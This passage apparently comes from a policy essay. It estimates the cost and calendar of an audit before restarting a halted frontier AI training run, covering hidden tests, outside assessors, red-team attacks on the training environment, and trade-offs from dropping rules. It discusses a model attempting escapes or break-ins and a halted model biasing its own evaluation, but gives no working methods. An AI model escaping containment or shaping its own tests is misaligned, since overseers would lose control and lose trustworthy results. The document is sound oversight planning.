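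Each scenario also needs a second specialist to check it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a major update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, even though experts had written and vetted them. An error could be worse here if a faulty scorer recorded a break-in as clean.

The table uses $150 an hour for expert time, so reading one session for 15 minutes costs $37.50, which is within the $5 to $50 per item that the software-testing vendor ContextQA quotes for human review. There is no published price for an attack on a frontier training environment, so the hours for that are a guess. Both figures for the outside assessors are based on a team the size of the one METR used for its study of Anthropic. The lower figure is for four weeks of work, and the higher one is for eleven weeks, as long as METR's team worked.

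| Item | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 scenarios | $600,000 | $6,000,000 | $200 to $2,000 each |
| Five simulated workplaces | $100,000 | $1,500,000 | $20,000 to $300,000 each |
| Checking the scenarios | $225,000 | $450,000 | 30 to 60 minutes each |
| 7,300 sessions | $13,000 | $409,000 | $1.84 to $56 each |
| Unaided reading | $11,000 | $113,000 | 300 or 3,000 sessions |
| Attack on the environment | $72,000 | $480,000 | 480 to 3,200 hours |
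| Outside assessors | $60,000 | $165,000 | 400 to 1,100 hours |
| Total | $1.1 million | $9.1 million | |

The 7,300 sessions are the 3,000 hidden ones, the second assessor's 300 and the 4,000 used to test the fix. The cost total omits computing for the small training runs. It could also be too low because a hidden test can have only one buyer, and Barber and Denain heard that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much. If the quoted task prices don't include exclusivity, the high cost total could reach about $33 million.

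Two ways to save money on ordinary benchmarks would be a mistake here. Hugging Face describes a method that shrank a 14,000-question test to 100 questions with about 2% error. The smaller test is fine for ranking models but too small to reliably find something that happens once in 1,000 sessions. *EarlyEval* (2026) saves money by predicting how an agent's run will end and stopping it early, which would miss an attempt late in the run.

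### The calendar

| Step | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Seal the logs and list every use of the halted model | 1 week | 2 weeks |
| 2. Sign the criteria and the rules for disagreement | 1 week | 2 weeks |
| 3. Attack, repair and retest the environment | 3 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 4. Test the fix on small models, then apply it to the halted one | 1 week | 3 weeks |
| 5. Run the hidden test, then score, read and repeat it | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
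| 6. Correct factual errors in the assessors' report and decide | 1 week | 2 weeks |
| Total | 9 weeks | 21 weeks |

These durations are estimates. They fit the audit levels that Brundage and colleagues propose. *No Standards for AI Auditing?* (gu-log, 2026) summarises the lowest level as taking a few weeks and the next as taking a few months.

The fast schedule assumes that the scenarios already exist. If 60 specialists each wrote one a day, writing 3,000 would take ten weeks. If they started once the parties had signed the criteria, they would finish at the end of week 12, but the hidden test is due to begin in week 7. The restart would then take 15 weeks instead of 9. Reading the sessions unaided needn't add a delay, because ten people could read all 3,000 in under two weeks, for about $113,000.

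Even nine weeks is several times as long as either of OpenAI's training pauses. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, or $52 million a day. If a halt left a tenth of that computing idle, each week would cost about $36 million, more than the most expensive version of the evaluation. A developer would move many of the machines to other work, so the real loss would be smaller. Paying for a stock of hidden scenarios in advance would still be sensible.

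The approval should also expire. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop holding. In this restart, the approval covers the first tenth of the run, and ends sooner if the model gets new tools or a drill fails. Before the next stage, reviewers examine the run's 100,000 real sessions, so this review requires no new scenarios.

### Leaks, scarce people and lost time

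The assessors' report on the environment will list working ways to escape from it. The list would help an attacker, or the next model if it got into the training data. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having AI summarise information that is too sensitive to share. In a restart, that is safe only if neither the halted model nor related models write the summaries. To limit leaks of the hidden test, each of the 60 writers sees only their own 50 scenarios.

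Barber and Denain heard that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work, and one researcher wondered how to tell whether contractors were using language models. Such use would be a serious problem here, because a writer who secretly used the halted model would make the test depend on it. Assessors are even scarcer. METR has six people at Anthropic and Apollo had six at OpenAI, so if two companies halted training in the same month, one might have to wait for assessors.

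Excluding the halted model also slows safety research. For 9 to 21 weeks, the developer would have to use an older model for most of that work. The agreement reduces the slowdown by letting the halted model propose fixes and look for holes in the environment.

The developer would also fall behind its rivals during a 21-week halt, and it might well abandon the full procedure halfway through. That is a good reason to decide beforehand which parts it could drop.

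### Dropping one rule at a time

| Rule dropped | Money saved | Time saved | Claim that weakens most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating producers from judges | Little | About a week | Fix |
| Hidden tests | $0.9 million to $8 million | Up to six weeks | Access |
| Outside replication | $0.1 million to $0.6 million | One to three weeks | Containment |
| Human-only review | $11,000 to $113,000 | About a week | Access |

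Without separate judges, the team that wants the fix to work would decide which pairs of models to compare and which rival explanations to ignore. The access test would still be sound, since outsiders run it.

Dropping the hidden tests saves the most money. The developer would run 3,000 sessions from its existing tests, but a clean result might mean only that the model had trained on similar tests. Replaying real work with simulated tools is a cheaper substitute for the hidden tests, though the developer has already seen all of that material. According to AI Brief (2026), OpenAI tried this on 120,000 internal coding sessions, and its predictions in the wider study had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the predicted rate were 1 in 1,500, the true rate could therefore easily be 1 in 1,000.

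Without outside replication, only the company's own engineers and models would attack the environment, and they might share the assumption that left the hole open. The company would also hold the hidden test and could run it more than once.

Human-only review is the easiest rule to keep, so there is little reason to drop it. Without it, the access claim would rest entirely on programs and AI reviewers, and nobody would notice if a definition failed to capture what it was meant to.

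A developer that can't afford the full procedure would do better to keep all four rules and make a weaker claim. With 300 scenarios instead of 3,000, the total cost falls to between $0.3 million and $3.1 million. Two people can read every session unaided in about a week, so the result doesn't depend on AI reviewers. A clean result would support a limit of only 1 attempt per 100 sessions, which is too weak for a run of a million sessions. It might be enough for a first stage of 10,000 sessions, in which the environment would have to withstand up to about 100 attempts.
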